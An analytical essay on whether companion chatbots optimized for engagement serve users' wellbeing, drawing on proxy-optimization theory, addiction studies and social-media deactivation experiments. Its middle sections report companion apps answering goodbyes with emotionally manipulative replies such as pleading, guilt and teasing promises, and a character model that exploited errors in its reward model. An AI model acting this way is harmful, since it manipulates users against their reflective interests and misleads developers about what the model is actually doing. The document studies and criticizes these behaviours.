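Driving an omitted attribute to its floor need not be a disaster, because the floor may be quite comfortable. A second theorem gives two conditions that make it one. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. (Formally, the set of possible states with at least a given utility must be compact.) This holds if the attributes contribute to utility and cost separately, every attribute has diminishing returns, and costs don't shrink toward nothing. The second condition is that the omitted attribute's floor is low enough.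 For any level of utility, a sufficiently low floor guarantees that full optimization of the proxy ends below that level.

In a similar but smaller example with invented numbers, Dana has four free hours each evening to divide between the chatbot (c hours) and other people (f hours), and her wellbeing is √c + 2√f. The square roots give both activities diminishing returns, and the 2 makes time with people worth more. With no chatbot, her wellbeing is 4. It peaks at about 4.47 with 48 minutes of chat, and the hour she actually spends is nearly as good. Past two hours and 34 minutes, she is worse off than with no chatbot. A company that tested versions averaging 20 and 40 minutes would correctly find that engagement and wellbeing rise together. If it then trained for engagement without limit, she would spend all four hours on the chatbot and her wellbeing would fall to 2, half its level with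 no chatbot. The loss stops there because she can't spend less than zero hours with people, whereas the theorem's unlimited losses require wellbeing to be able to fall much lower.

Adding more signals to a proxy does not by itself solve the problem. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell modeled a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community wellbeing. Total utility eventually fell below its starting level whichever two attributes the proxy included.

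The theorem describes the result of unlimited optimization, but companies stop well short of that. Han and colleagues penalized their model for drifting from its starting point, and users with jobs and families will not chat for four hours however good the chatbot is. The conflict between attributes may also appear only later in optimization. If a chatbot keeps forgetting what people told it yesterday, fixing its memory could raise both engagement and wellbeing. Gains in engagement are therefore more suspect in a mature product, where the company has already made the improvements that raise both.

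Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that people can keep utility rising by regularly revising the proxy to reward whatever matters most at the time. The proof assumes that the optimizer wastes nothing and moves slowly compared with the revisions. Timing is a problem for companion models, because friendships change more slowly than companies release new versions.

### When the chatbot changes what people want

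So far, what is good for Dana has stayed fixed while the model changed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. In their model, a person scores each of an AI's actions according to their preferences, beliefs and emotions, which those actions can change.

In one paper's main example, an AI can either show a man named Bob a conspiracy theory or do nothing at each step. Bob initially scores the first theory at −100, but seeing it turns him into a believer, who scores each later one at +100. Showing him one at each of three steps therefore gives a total of +100. An AI that maximizes the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step will make him a believer, and he will be sincerely satisfied by the end.

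Now suppose the AI is a support model and the action is urging a depressed man to leave the house. He hates it the first time and is grateful afterwards. His scores could be identical to Bob's, yet most people would want the support model to go ahead. Carroll and colleagues make the same point by retelling Bob's example with a different story. We may not be able to tell from the scores alone which influence is legitimate, so someone has to make a moral judgment about whose scores to use.

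They compare eight ways of choosing, and find a fault in each.

| Scores that count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The AI gains by making people easier to please |
| The person's at the end | The same, and earlier objections count for nothing |
| The person's at the start | The AI holds people to wants they might have outgrown |
| Those the person would have had without the AI | The AI gets no credit for helping people change for the better |
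| The person's at each moment, with a ban on influence | The AI may have almost nothing left to do |
| The person's immediate reaction only | Quick influence such as clickbait still pays |
| One set of wants that someone picks as correct | Someone has to pick it, and pursuing it may still change the person |
| All of them, with a rule that the AI must leave none worse off by its own standard | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

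Most signals that companies use resemble a row of this table. Return visits reflect users as they are at the time, after any influence the chatbot has already had. A survey after six months is closer to using the person's scores at the end, while training on what a user asked for at sign-up is closer to using the scores at the start. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a therapy chatbot built around a user's initial preferences, which might keep encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought that the user would otherwise have come to question.

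Training a model only on users' immediate reactions limits its slow influence on them, because it can't learn a plan that takes a month to work if training scores only the next reply. But if the company then releases whichever version keeps the most users for a week, it selects over that longer period for anything that makes people want to return, including changes in the people themselves. Trials can test whether companion models change users' later demand.

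One response is to accept that AI will shape what people want and to try to govern how it does so. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues that changes in preferences should be coherent, grounded in fact, free of manipulation and endorsed by the person on reflection. It distinguishes passing wants from practical goals, identity and lasting values. Dana may want to chat one night while also having the goal of seeing her friends more, and a chatbot that served only her wish to chat would fail this standard. The standard gives a company more to check than a single score does. It does not fully solve the problem, because a year of conversations could also change Dana's values, and with them what she endorses on reflection.

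Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic. People usually find acceptable ways to help friends and children whose wants are changing, without a theory of which wants should count. Often the old and new wants don't conflict either. Dana a year ago and Dana now would probably both be glad if the chatbot reminded her of her sister's birthday.

A company can measure how much its chatbot changes what users want by withholding it from a randomly chosen group and asking both groups the same questions. Suppose that after six months the users care less about seeing friends than the group without the chatbot does. If similar shares of both groups answered, the chatbot is the likely cause. The company would still have to decide whether to judge the chatbot by what its users want now or by what they would have wanted without it.

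## Engagement as evidence of value

A company could leave that decision to users and infer their answer from what they do. If Dana comes back every night, the chatbot must be worth something to her. This reasoning is the main defense of engagement, the signal companies have the most of.

### Five measures of use

Engagement can mean time spent, messages sent, return visits, retention over months, or a paid subscription. Two versions of Dana with identical habits would score the same on these measures. One enjoys her hour with the chatbot and is better off for it, while the other is dependent and wants the chatbot as much as ever but has stopped enjoying it.

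| Measure | If Dana is satisfied | If Dana is dependent |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | An hour a night, as she intended | An hour a night, half of it after she meant to go to bed |
| Messages | 30 a night | 30 a night, a few of them attempts to say goodnight |
| Return visits | Seven days a week | Seven days a week |
| Retention | Active after a year | Active after a year, unless she has quit in disgust |
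| Subscription | Renews because it is worth the price | Renews because she can't face losing it |

The company sees only the numbers, which are usually the same in both columns.

The measures reflect different kinds of decisions. People decide in a second or two whether to send one more message, often late at night. They decide perhaps once a day whether to open the app, and they have a month to decide whether to keep paying. Slower decisions are better evidence of value because they leave more time to reconsider, but the measures based on them are cruder. A subscription that renews automatically may not reflect any decision, and retention counts a person who got better and left as a loss, which matters most for mental health apps.

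The measures can also diverge when a company optimizes for one of them, as Chai Research found in 2023 with a filter that discarded low-scoring replies before users saw them. Irvine and colleagues trained three versions of the filter, each with a different definition of a good reply, and tested each on a separate group of new users for 30 days. The table shows the change relative to a group with no filter.

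| A reply counted as good if the user | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| kept writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| did not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| did both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Of the three filters, the one that lengthened conversations most did the least for retention, so a company choosing by conversation length would have picked the worst one even for its own commercial purposes.

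Irvine and colleagues tracked conversation length, requests for a different reply, star ratings and retention. They did not ask whether users felt less lonely or slept worse. The star ratings were not very informative either, since 84 percent of them were the maximum four stars. The filter may well have made the app better for people, because a reply that users don't want to replace is probably a better one. But the experiment would have produced the same figures if the filter had made users more dependent.

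### The case for engagement

The argument that engagement shows value has four premises:

1. People choose how to spend their time.
2. They choose what they expect to benefit them most.
3. Their expectations are roughly right.
4. The product does not create the want that it satisfies.

If all four hold, people could not have spent any of their hours with a chatbot much better doing something else, so a version that attracts more hours is a better version.

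All four premises are plausible for companion models. Nobody has to talk to one, and a phone offers plenty of other ways to spend an evening. By her hundredth conversation, Dana can predict what the next one will be like far better than most people can when they choose a degree or a house. People were also lonely long before chatbots existed.

An employee who looks at Dana's usage and concludes that she should go out more knows much less about her life than she does. Dana may have reasons for seeing less of her friends that she has never typed into a chatbot. Perhaps one of them was cruel to her after her father died. If the company counts her visits instead, nobody there has to decide how she ought to live.

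Engagement data are also practical. Every user supplies them, including the many who ignore surveys, and they cost almost nothing to collect. They respond to small changes. Irvine and colleagues found that one extra second of delay shortened conversations by 3 percent, an effect that no wellbeing questionnaire would detect. Engagement is also hard for users to fake, because they have to spend an hour to register an hour of use, whereas they can tick "very satisfied" on a survey out of politeness.

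### The impulsive and the reflective self

The argument fails if people do things that they don't, on reflection, want to do. A guest at a party may finish a bowl of potato chips while hoping that the host won't refill it. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, use this example to introduce a mathematical model of online platforms. The platform in their model aims only to benefit its users, but it judges that benefit by how much they consume. Because the model leaves out the profit motive, any harm comes from misreading what users want.

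Kleinberg and colleagues designed the model for feeds of posts and videos, but it also works if each item is a chatbot's reply. Each user has two selves. The reflective self gets an average value v from each reply for as long as it has a use for the conversation, and after each reply it still wants more with probability q. The time each reply takes would be worth W if spent elsewhere. The impulsive self cares only about the current reply. With probability p, which they call "moreishness", that reply appeals to it and the user carries on automatically, whatever the reflective self wants.

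A visit therefore has two phases. In the first, which lasts 1/(1 − q) replies on average, the user gains v − W from each reply. In the second, the reflective self has finished but the impulsive self has not. That phase lasts p/(1 − p) replies on average, and each costs W and gives nothing back. Adding the phases together gives

average length of a visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

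The reflective self decides whether to visit at all, and stays away if the net benefit would be negative.

Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.9, so an average visit contains ten replies worth having. The table shows what happens as the company makes its replies more likely to leave users wanting another and changes nothing else.

| Moreishness (p) | Replies per visit | Net benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|
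| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 (the user stays away) |

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness (the pull to keep consuming) changes, engagement peaks at the point where the user's benefit reaches zero. Engagement can nearly double while the user loses nine tenths of the benefit, and then the user abruptly quits. A company in this position would see engagement rise with every release until people suddenly began deleting the app.

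Now suppose that p stays at 0 and the company raises q to 0.95, so that more of the conversation is useful to users. Visits lengthen to 20 replies and the net benefit doubles to 20. From visit length alone, the company could hardly distinguish this improvement from the change that left users with a benefit of 1.

Real changes are likely to mix the two. If replies become more valuable as they become more moreish, with v equal to 2 + p, the net benefit rises until visits average about 12 replies, then falls to zero at about 30. More engagement would then be good for users up to that peak and bad for them beyond it, as in the earlier example of Dana's four free hours.

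Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that the most engaging content can fall short of the most beneficial in two ways, through moreishness or through padding. Suppose a support chatbot teaches a breathing exercise in five replies, each worth 3 to the user and taking up time worth 1. The net benefit is 10. If the chatbot spreads the same lesson over ten replies worth 1.5 each, engagement doubles and the net benefit falls to 5. This happens even if the user has perfect self-control.

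In this model, engagement is a good guide to value when nothing on offer is very moreish and everything is about equally valuable. Chatbots have one advantage over feeds that play the next video automatically, because people have to write a message to get the next reply, which gives the reflective self more chances to stop. Ending a reply with a question probably removes some of those chances.

The reflective self in the model correctly predicts that the impulsive self will prolong the visit, and allows for this when deciding whether to come. So the premise that people's expectations are correct still holds, but the premise that their choices follow those expectations fails. Because the reflective self decides whether to visit but not how long to stay, the number and frequency of visits are better evidence of value than the time spent on each. If a new version makes visits longer but rarer,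 the company should suspect moreishness. If it makes them both longer and more frequent, it is probably an improvement.

### How much use people would rather avoid

*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) revisits a 2020 experiment in which the same researchers measured self-control problems in about 2,000 American adults. Participants installed an app that recorded their phone use, and the study concentrated on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers treat addiction as a combination of habit formation, in which use today increases use later, and a self-control problem, in which people plan to use something less and then don't.

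To measure habit formation, the researchers paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 39 percent, or 56 minutes a day. Six weeks after the payments stopped, the group still used the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group. Part of their earlier desire to use the apps had come from habit. That counts against the premise that the product does not create the want it satisfies. Allcott and colleagues note, however, that a habit can be harmless, as when people learn to get more out of something.

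To measure self-control, the researchers gave another randomly chosen group a tool for setting daily time limits on their apps. The limits took effect the next day. Using the tool was optional and unpaid, yet 89 percent of the group set limits, and the group's use fell by 16 percent over 12 weeks. On average, participants were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks. People who wanted every minute they spent on Instagram would have no reason to pay for a tool that locks them out of it.

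The researchers then fitted an economic model to both results and estimated that participants would have used the apps 31 percent less, or 48 minutes less a day, without self-control problems. The effect varied widely, from less than 10 extra minutes a day for 22 percent of participants to more than 100 for 13 percent. Participants also consistently underestimated how much they would use the apps in future. This weakens the premise that people's expectations are roughly right, which Kleinberg and colleagues had not challenged.

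The 31 percent estimate depends on the economic model, whereas the 16 percent fall is a direct experimental result. The participants had volunteered through Facebook advertisements, and the researchers guided them through setting their limits, which probably made the tool more effective. But adjusting the sample to resemble American adults raises the estimate. The experiment did not cover chatbots, and social media have changed since 2020. Overuse also does not make a product worthless, and economists who put a monetary value on Facebook find that it is large.

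An average is also the wrong number for choosing between versions of a chatbot. Suppose users would want to keep 69 of every 100 minutes they now spend. If a new version adds ten minutes, the company needs to know how many of those ten they would want to keep. They might want all ten if the chatbot has become better at remembering what they tell it, or none if the added minutes come from keeping them up late. Allcott and colleagues suggest a way to tell these cases apart. They call a feature addictive if people use it in the moment but would choose in advance not to have it. For example, the company could ask Dana in the afternoon whether she wants the chatbot to raise a new subject whenever she says goodnight.

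### What happens when users say goodbye

Companion apps often do something similar. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six of them respond when a user tries to leave. A language model played the user, exchanged four messages with the chatbot and then said goodbye. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and sorted them by hand.

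In five of the apps, 37.4 percent of the replies to a goodbye were emotionally manipulative by the researchers' definition. The rates were 59 percent for PolyBuzz, 57 percent for Talkie, 31 percent for Replika, 26.5 percent for Character.AI and 13.5 percent for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, is designed for wellbeing and had none. Some replies expressed surprise that the user was leaving so soon or claimed that the chatbot would suffer. Others tempted the user with a secret or a selfie, or described grabbing the user's arm.

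The audit by De Freitas and colleagues leaves open whether training, developers' instructions or something else produced this behavior. Chai had the lowest rate of the five, even though it had published its method of selecting replies for engagement two years earlier. Role-play may account for some of the behavior, since several of the apps offer fictional characters, and a character written as possessive might grab a user's arm in the story.

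The researchers then tested whether such replies keep people chatting. They had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a chatbot named Jessie, then told them to say goodbye. Jessie answered with a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies, chosen at random. Participants could then leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a later study, 1,137 other people read one of these exchanges, imagined that it came from an app they used, and rated how likely they would be to quit the app.

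| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| One more thing to say before the user goes | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demanding an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Surprise at leaving so soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Pleading that it needs the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

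All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral farewell did, and enjoyment did not explain the difference. The promise of one more thing worked by making people curious. With the other replies, anger led people to send more messages but did not make them stay longer. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In 75 percent of them, the participant said again that they were leaving, and many did so politely. After the chatbot pleaded that it existed only for them, one participant wrote "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol", a message that an engagement metric would count in the chatbot's favor.

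A third experiment compared the promise of one more thing with a neutral farewell after conversations of 5 and 15 minutes. The promise kept people longer in both cases. People who received it were more curious than the neutral group, at about 68 points out of 100 compared with 51, but they didn't expect to enjoy continuing any more than that group did.

These experiments give the clearest evidence against the premise that the product only satisfies wants that users already have. Seconds before Jessie claimed to have one more thing to say, nobody wanted to hear it. Creating a want is not always a fault. A good novel makes readers want the next chapter, but they generally enjoy it, whereas Jessie's users stayed longer without expecting more enjoyment.

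Even the most effective reply added only 82 seconds on average. The participants were also paid and said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so they may have been less eager to leave than someone who had to be elsewhere. A company running an A/B test would still see a clear gain, and could ship the new version without anyone reading the replies that produced the gain.

The last column of the table suggests that selecting for retention would only partly correct this, because only some manipulative replies made people more inclined to quit. Grabbing, pleading and demanding an answer did, but the promise of one more thing, which kept people longest, did not. A company that selected for both long conversations and high retention would tend to drop the clinging replies and keep the teasing ones. However, these are stated intentions about an imaginary app, and repeated teasing might drive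 people away in time.

It is less clear whether users notice the teasing. *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026) quotes De Freitas as saying that people are "not very good at detecting" this kind of manipulation. But participants in the study rated the promise of one more thing as more manipulative than a neutral farewell, so they noticed it to some degree, yet they were no more inclined to quit.

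De Freitas also told Karpas that people return again and again to a good friend, but that a needy or abusive partner also demands their constant presence. Frequent visits are therefore weaker evidence of value for a companion AI than they would be in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, where the reflective self decides whether to visit. Dana, for example, may open the app at ten every night out of habit.

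### What companies say they optimize for

Meta's researchers say they optimize their character model for engagement, and they found in a live test that its twelfth version had failed to increase it. Before the test, the reward model scored that version's replies above the previous version's 70.7 percent of the time on conversations from real users, when successful versions typically scored between 50 and 65 percent. On conversations from internal testing, the figure was only 43.7 percent. In the live test, depth of engagement fell by 2.9 percent and breadth barely changed. The character model had learned to exploit the reward model's errors. Nie and colleagues now treat a preference rate above 65 percent, or a wide gap between the two rates, as a warning. The live test exposed the failure because it measured engagement directly in real users. But if the twelfth version had raised engagement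 and made people lonelier, it would have counted as a success in that test.

In its August 2025 statement *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, OpenAI rejects time spent and clicks as measures of success. The company says it cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for, and adds, "Often, less time in the product is a sign it worked." But it also pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. It expects people to subscribe for the long term if ChatGPT helps them, and concludes that its goals are aligned with theirs.

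Preferring return visits to time spent makes sense for tasks. Someone who gets a clear explanation of a blood test in four minutes and comes back a month later with another question has probably benefited both times. Padding would lengthen the first visit and might prevent the second. But Dana comes for company, which isn't a task she can finish. If the chatbot helped her rebuild her friendships, she would visit less often. That could count as success under OpenAI's reasoning about time, but the chatbot would seem to have become less useful under its reasoning about visits.

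OpenAI's sources of income have also changed. In 2025, its argument that its goals were aligned with its users' relied on subscriptions, and a subscriber on a fixed monthly plan pays the same amount regardless of use. According to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), advertising in ChatGPT reached an annual rate of $1 billion less than 200 days after launch. Advertising income generally grows with use, because longer or more frequent visits leave room for more ads. This doesn't show that OpenAI has changed what it optimizes for, but it gives the company a new reason to value time spent.

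In its August 2025 statement, OpenAI also announced reminders to take a break during long sessions, with a choice between "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". Kleinberg and colleagues point out that such an interruption can serve as a measurement. A user who still wants the conversation will carry on, while one who has stayed only on impulse gets a chance to leave. OpenAI could show the reminder to a random half of users in long sessions and compare how soon each half leaves. Some would leave only because the reminder suggested it, so OpenAI would also have to ask them the next day whether they were glad they had stopped.

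## What happens when people are paid to stop

A break reminder tests only the last few minutes of a session, so researchers use deactivation experiments to find out whether people are better off with a product at all. They pay a randomly chosen group of users to stop for a while and compare them with users who carry on. Researchers have done this with Facebook, Instagram and AI assistants, and each time the people who stopped did slightly better on at least one measure of wellbeing, although they had been using the product every day by choice.

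### How the experiments work

Researchers first ask each user for the smallest payment they would take to stop, which economists call their willingness to accept. People might exaggerate to get more money, so Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, used a method that made honesty the best strategy. A computer picked an offer in advance and kept it hidden. If the offer was above the price a participant named, the participant had to stop using Facebook for four weeks and received the full offer. If it was below, they could keep using Facebook but received nothing. Suppose someone's real price is $80. Naming $120 would not raise the payment and could make them miss a $100 offer. Naming $50 could commit them to stopping for $60.

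The computer randomly assigned the hidden offers, almost all of which were either $102 or nothing. Of the 2,743 people who named a price, 1,661 (61 percent) asked for less than $102, so whether they stopped depended only on which offer they were assigned.

The researchers then have to check that people stop. A Facebook profile page disappears while its owner's account is inactive, so a program looked for each page about four times a day and emailed anyone who had come back. Accounts were inactive on 90 percent of checks in the paid group and 2 percent in the control group. To account for people who came back early, the researchers in effect divided the difference in outcomes between the groups by the difference in the share of checks that found accounts inactive. Dividing by 0.88 turns a difference of 0.08 standard deviations into an estimated effect of 0.09.

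If researchers neither pay participants to cut back nor check that they do, a study may test little more than the effect of telling them to. *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?* (Dolan, 2026) reports on four experiments with more than 870 young adults, some of whom were told to keep their social media use under 30 or 60 minutes a day. Their mental health did not improve, but the vast majority of them went over the limit, so the result is weak evidence of what would have happened if they had kept to it.

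In all these deactivation experiments, the control group stopped too, for a day or a week. If only one group had to stop, people who hated the idea would drop out of that group alone, and the two groups would no longer be alike. Because both groups know they are in a study about quitting, they are also less likely to answer differently to please the researchers. In the 2018 experiment, everyone had to go through the nuisance of deactivating, so the prices people named reflected the loss of Facebook, not the nuisance. But if a short break does people lasting good, the control group benefits too, and the comparison misses that benefit.

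| Product and year | People randomized | Time off (paid group / control group) | Paid group compared with control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | 1,661 | 4 weeks / 1 day | Wellbeing 0.09 SD higher |
| Facebook, 2020 | 19,857 | 6 weeks / 1 week | Emotional state 0.060 SD better |
| Instagram, 2020 | 15,585 | 6 weeks / 1 week | Emotional state 0.041 SD better, not significant after correction |
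| AI assistants, 2026 | 625 | 2 weeks / 1 day | Loneliness 0.10 SD lower |

### Facebook and Instagram

In the 2018 experiment, the largest improvements were higher life satisfaction (by 0.12 standard deviations) and lower anxiety (by 0.10). Depression and happiness improved slightly less. Average happiness rose by 0.12 points on a scale from 1 to 7. People's replies to daily text messages about how they felt at that moment showed no significant change. Only 24 of the 1,661 participants missed the final survey, so dropout can hardly explain the result.

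The experiment also shows how large an error confounding can cause. When Allcott and colleagues compared heavier and lighter users at the start, as many earlier studies had done, Facebook appeared about three times as harmful as they found it to be when they randomized.

People who left Facebook gained about an hour a day. They reported spending more of their time with friends and family, but also more of it watching television alone. They didn't list more friends they had met in person that week. They also followed the news less and knew less about it, and their political views became less polarized.

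The 2020 experiment was about 20 times larger, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, helped run it. According to *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025), outside academics had the final say over the analysis and Meta could not block publication. Users who were willing to stop for $25 a week were randomly assigned to six weeks off or one, and Meta switched off their accounts. At the end, they reported how much of the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

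The improvement among Facebook users was very unlikely to be due to chance. The Instagram result is less certain. Its p-value was 0.016, which means that a difference at least that large would turn up 1.6 percent of the time if Instagram had no effect. That would pass the usual 5 percent test on its own, but the researchers had planned to examine 61 outcomes, most of them political. If none of the 61 effects were real, about three would still pass by luck. Correcting for this raises the Instagram figure to 0.14, which is above the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

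About a quarter of the participants let the researchers track their phones, which gave a better record of how they spent their time than the 2018 surveys had. People who stopped using Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on its app, but their total time on apps fell by only 9 minutes. The 20 minutes a day freed by leaving Instagram all went to other apps, such as TikTok and YouTube. The experiment therefore mostly compared using Facebook and Instagram with using other apps. Since the Instagram group gained no time offline, any improvement in their mood probably came from what they had stopped seeing. An experiment with a companion app would face a similar complication if its users moved to another chatbot.

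Both experiments ended around American elections, when reading a news feed is stressful. In 2020, the control groups felt worse around the election than before or after it. But the benefit of stopping was not significantly larger for people more involved in politics, so there is no clear sign that the election produced it.

### AI assistants

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the same design to chatbots. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and would give up AI for $40 a week. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, which made it harder to switch to another chatbot. It also checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from any device.

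Eighty-four percent of these people used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only 3.2 percent of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Yet over two weeks without AI, they became less lonely than the control group. They also reported more social support and more frequent in-person contact (0.18 standard deviations). The gap in time spent socializing widened over the two weeks, but the group without AI spent no less time working.

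About 8 percent of those who described their social lives during the break said they had turned to people for things they would otherwise have asked AI for, such as getting a recipe from a relative or working through an idea with a colleague. A chatbot can therefore displace contact with people even if its users don't treat it as a friend, because asking for help is one way people stay in touch. But 42 percent noticed little or no change in their social lives, and about 9 percent reported a worse or mixed experience.

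Mood and general psychological wellbeing did not detectably improve, so a company that measured only mood would have missed the main benefit of stopping. By contrast, Kirk and colleagues found that giving people warmer chatbots lifted their mood in the moment without improving their social health.

This evidence is weaker than the Facebook evidence. Zhao and colleagues planned the experiment to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, three times the one they found. By the earlier sample-size calculation, detecting an effect of 0.10 takes about 800 people per group even with good baseline scores, but only about 250 per group reached the final survey. Surveying the same people several times helped, but the reported p-value of 0.028 still implies a margin of error of about 0.09, so the true reduction in loneliness could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly twice the estimate. If the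 true effect is well below 0.09, the result reached significance only because chance exaggerated it.

By the final survey, 14 percent of the treatment group had also dropped out, compared with 26 percent of the control group, who had far less money at stake. In the 2020 social media experiment, the gap was about two percentage points. If the controls who left were mostly busy people with full social lives, those who remained would be lonelier than the original group, and giving up AI would look better than it was, whereas it would look worse if the loneliest controls left. The researchers' main method assumes that the answers they collected can account for who dropped out, which nobody can fully check.

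Among those who finished, 81 percent of the treatment group stayed off AI for the full two weeks, and 92 percent of the control group stayed off for their one required day. The researchers could see ChatGPT messages sent from a phone, but they relied on participants' own reports for other chatbots used on phones.

The main analysis also departed from the researchers' registered plan, which was to compare the groups' final scores, adjusting for starting scores. It instead used every survey and adjusted for demographics as well. That is a reasonable way to get more from a small sample, but choosing a method after the fact makes a chance result more likely. They report that the planned kind of comparison, reweighted to account for dropout, gave estimates of similar size and direction.

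Two weeks after the experiment ended, the treatment group was still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely, though only about 70 percent of the original participants answered. The treatment group also said they were using AI less, but the usage records that some of them shared showed no significant difference from the control group. The 2018 Facebook experiment had a similar discrepancy, so people may overestimate how much a break has changed them. A month after that experiment ended, the paid group reported 23 percent less time on the Facebook app than the control group, but among iPhone users, who could check the figure on their phones, the difference was only 8 percent and not significant.

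### Meta's internal study and the problem of expectations

There is no placebo for quitting Facebook, so people who stop know that they have stopped. If they expect to feel better, that expectation alone may change their answers.

Meta makes this objection about one of its own studies. *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (Insurance Journal, 2025) reports that lawyers for American school districts suing Meta quoted internal documents about a 2020 project, code-named Mercury, that the company ran with the survey firm Nielsen. Meta reportedly found that people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and compared themselves less with others. The lawyers allege that Meta then ended the work without publishing it and blamed the result on negative media coverage, while at least one employee privately insisted that the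 result was valid. Some early accounts extended the claim to Instagram, but the corrected Reuters report, *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (Horwitz, 2025), refers only to Facebook.

Meta says it stopped the study because the method was flawed. LegalReader's *Lawsuit* (2025) quotes Meta's spokesman Andy Stone, who wrote that "people who believed using Facebook was bad for them felt better" after stopping. Stone called the study a pilot to test whether a new design could overcome such expectations, and said it had failed. The underlying documents were not public when these reports appeared, so outsiders could not judge whether the pilot was as flawed as Meta says.

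The objection has some support in the 2018 data. People who thought well of Facebook beforehand were less likely to say afterwards that the break had been good for them. But Allcott and colleagues also asked participants whether they thought the researchers had an agenda, and the results were much the same among those who suspected one against Facebook. This is evidence that participants weren't answering to please the researchers, though a sincere belief that quitting is healthy may still have influenced their answers. In the AI experiment, a general expectation of feeling better should have improved mood at least as much as it reduced loneliness, but mood barely changed.

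Expectations probably account for some of the benefit, but no one knows how much. The finding attributed to Meta's pilot is unsurprising, since the published experiments point in the same direction. If the filing is accurate, it is more troubling that a company could run such a test, dislike the result and drop it without anyone outside the company knowing.

### Small averages

The average effects are small. In 2020, leaving Facebook would have moved a typical user from the 50th percentile of emotional state to about the 52nd. Averaged over both platforms and all three questions, the change was equivalent to about 4 in 100 people answering "often" instead of "sometimes" when asked how often they felt happy. Marginal Revolution's *Is this a lot or a little?* (2025), a blog post about the experiment, suggests that the platforms help people do practical things, such as staying in touch with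 friends, while causing "only a very modest annoyance".

A small average effect could also hide serious harm to a minority. The best evidence for this comes from women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram. Their emotional state improved by 0.111 standard deviations, more than twice the improvement in any other group of Instagram users defined by age and sex. But the researchers had not planned this comparison, and the differences between the groups fell just short of statistical significance. Leaving Facebook helped people over 35 more than younger people, which doesn't fit the usual worry about the young.

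It is also unclear whether vulnerable people lose the most from using Facebook. In the 2018 experiment, people who were less happy or had less of a social life gained more from leaving. In the much larger 2020 experiment, the benefit did not differ significantly with how people felt at the start. An experiment can only estimate group averages, because nobody can observe the same person both on and off Facebook in the same month. Some participants were delighted to be rid of it, but one who described spending a lot of time alone felt cut off from people they liked.

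The harm might also grow over years, or when everybody joins at once. Allcott and colleagues note that Facebook's arrival at American colleges in 2004 and 2005 worsened students' mental health by an estimated 0.085 standard deviations. Whole campuses were affected, yet the estimate is close to those from paying individuals to stop. But Facebook was a very different product then and didn't even have a news feed.

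Even if the effects are trivial, they are a problem for engagement as a target, because they show that the time people spent on Facebook was almost no guide to its effect on their mood. The 2018 participants chose to spend about an hour a day on it, and giving up that hour left them slightly better off. If time spent were a good sign of benefit to wellbeing, they should have been noticeably worse off.

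### Why people still want money to stop

The same people wanted a lot of money to give up Facebook. The median price for a four-week break was $100 among everyone who named one, and almost a fifth asked for more than $500. Yet about 80 percent of those who took the $102 and stopped said afterwards that the break had been good for them. The two groups overlap but are not identical, because the people who named the highest prices never stopped. Still, it is puzzling that those who did stop wanted payment for a break that most of them later said was good for them.

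One explanation is that people misjudge what life without Facebook would be like. If so, a month away should correct the mistake. Allcott and colleagues asked both groups, before and after the break, how much they would need to be paid for a further four weeks off Facebook. Compared with the control group, those who had taken the break lowered their price by at most 14 percent. So misjudgment probably explains some of the price, but not most of it.

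It is also possible that people want things from Facebook that a wellbeing questionnaire doesn't cover. Participants missed online groups and posting for family birthdays, and those who stopped knew less about current events. Someone could sensibly accept a little more anxiety to keep up with a scattered family. A desire theorist would give more weight to how much money people required to stop using Facebook, while a hedonist would give more weight to their mood.

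The prices people named do not seem to be precise valuations. When people in the paid group learned that they would get $102, the price they named for the following month jumped. A longer absence would have been harder to arrange, but their comments suggest that the figure they had just heard also influenced them.

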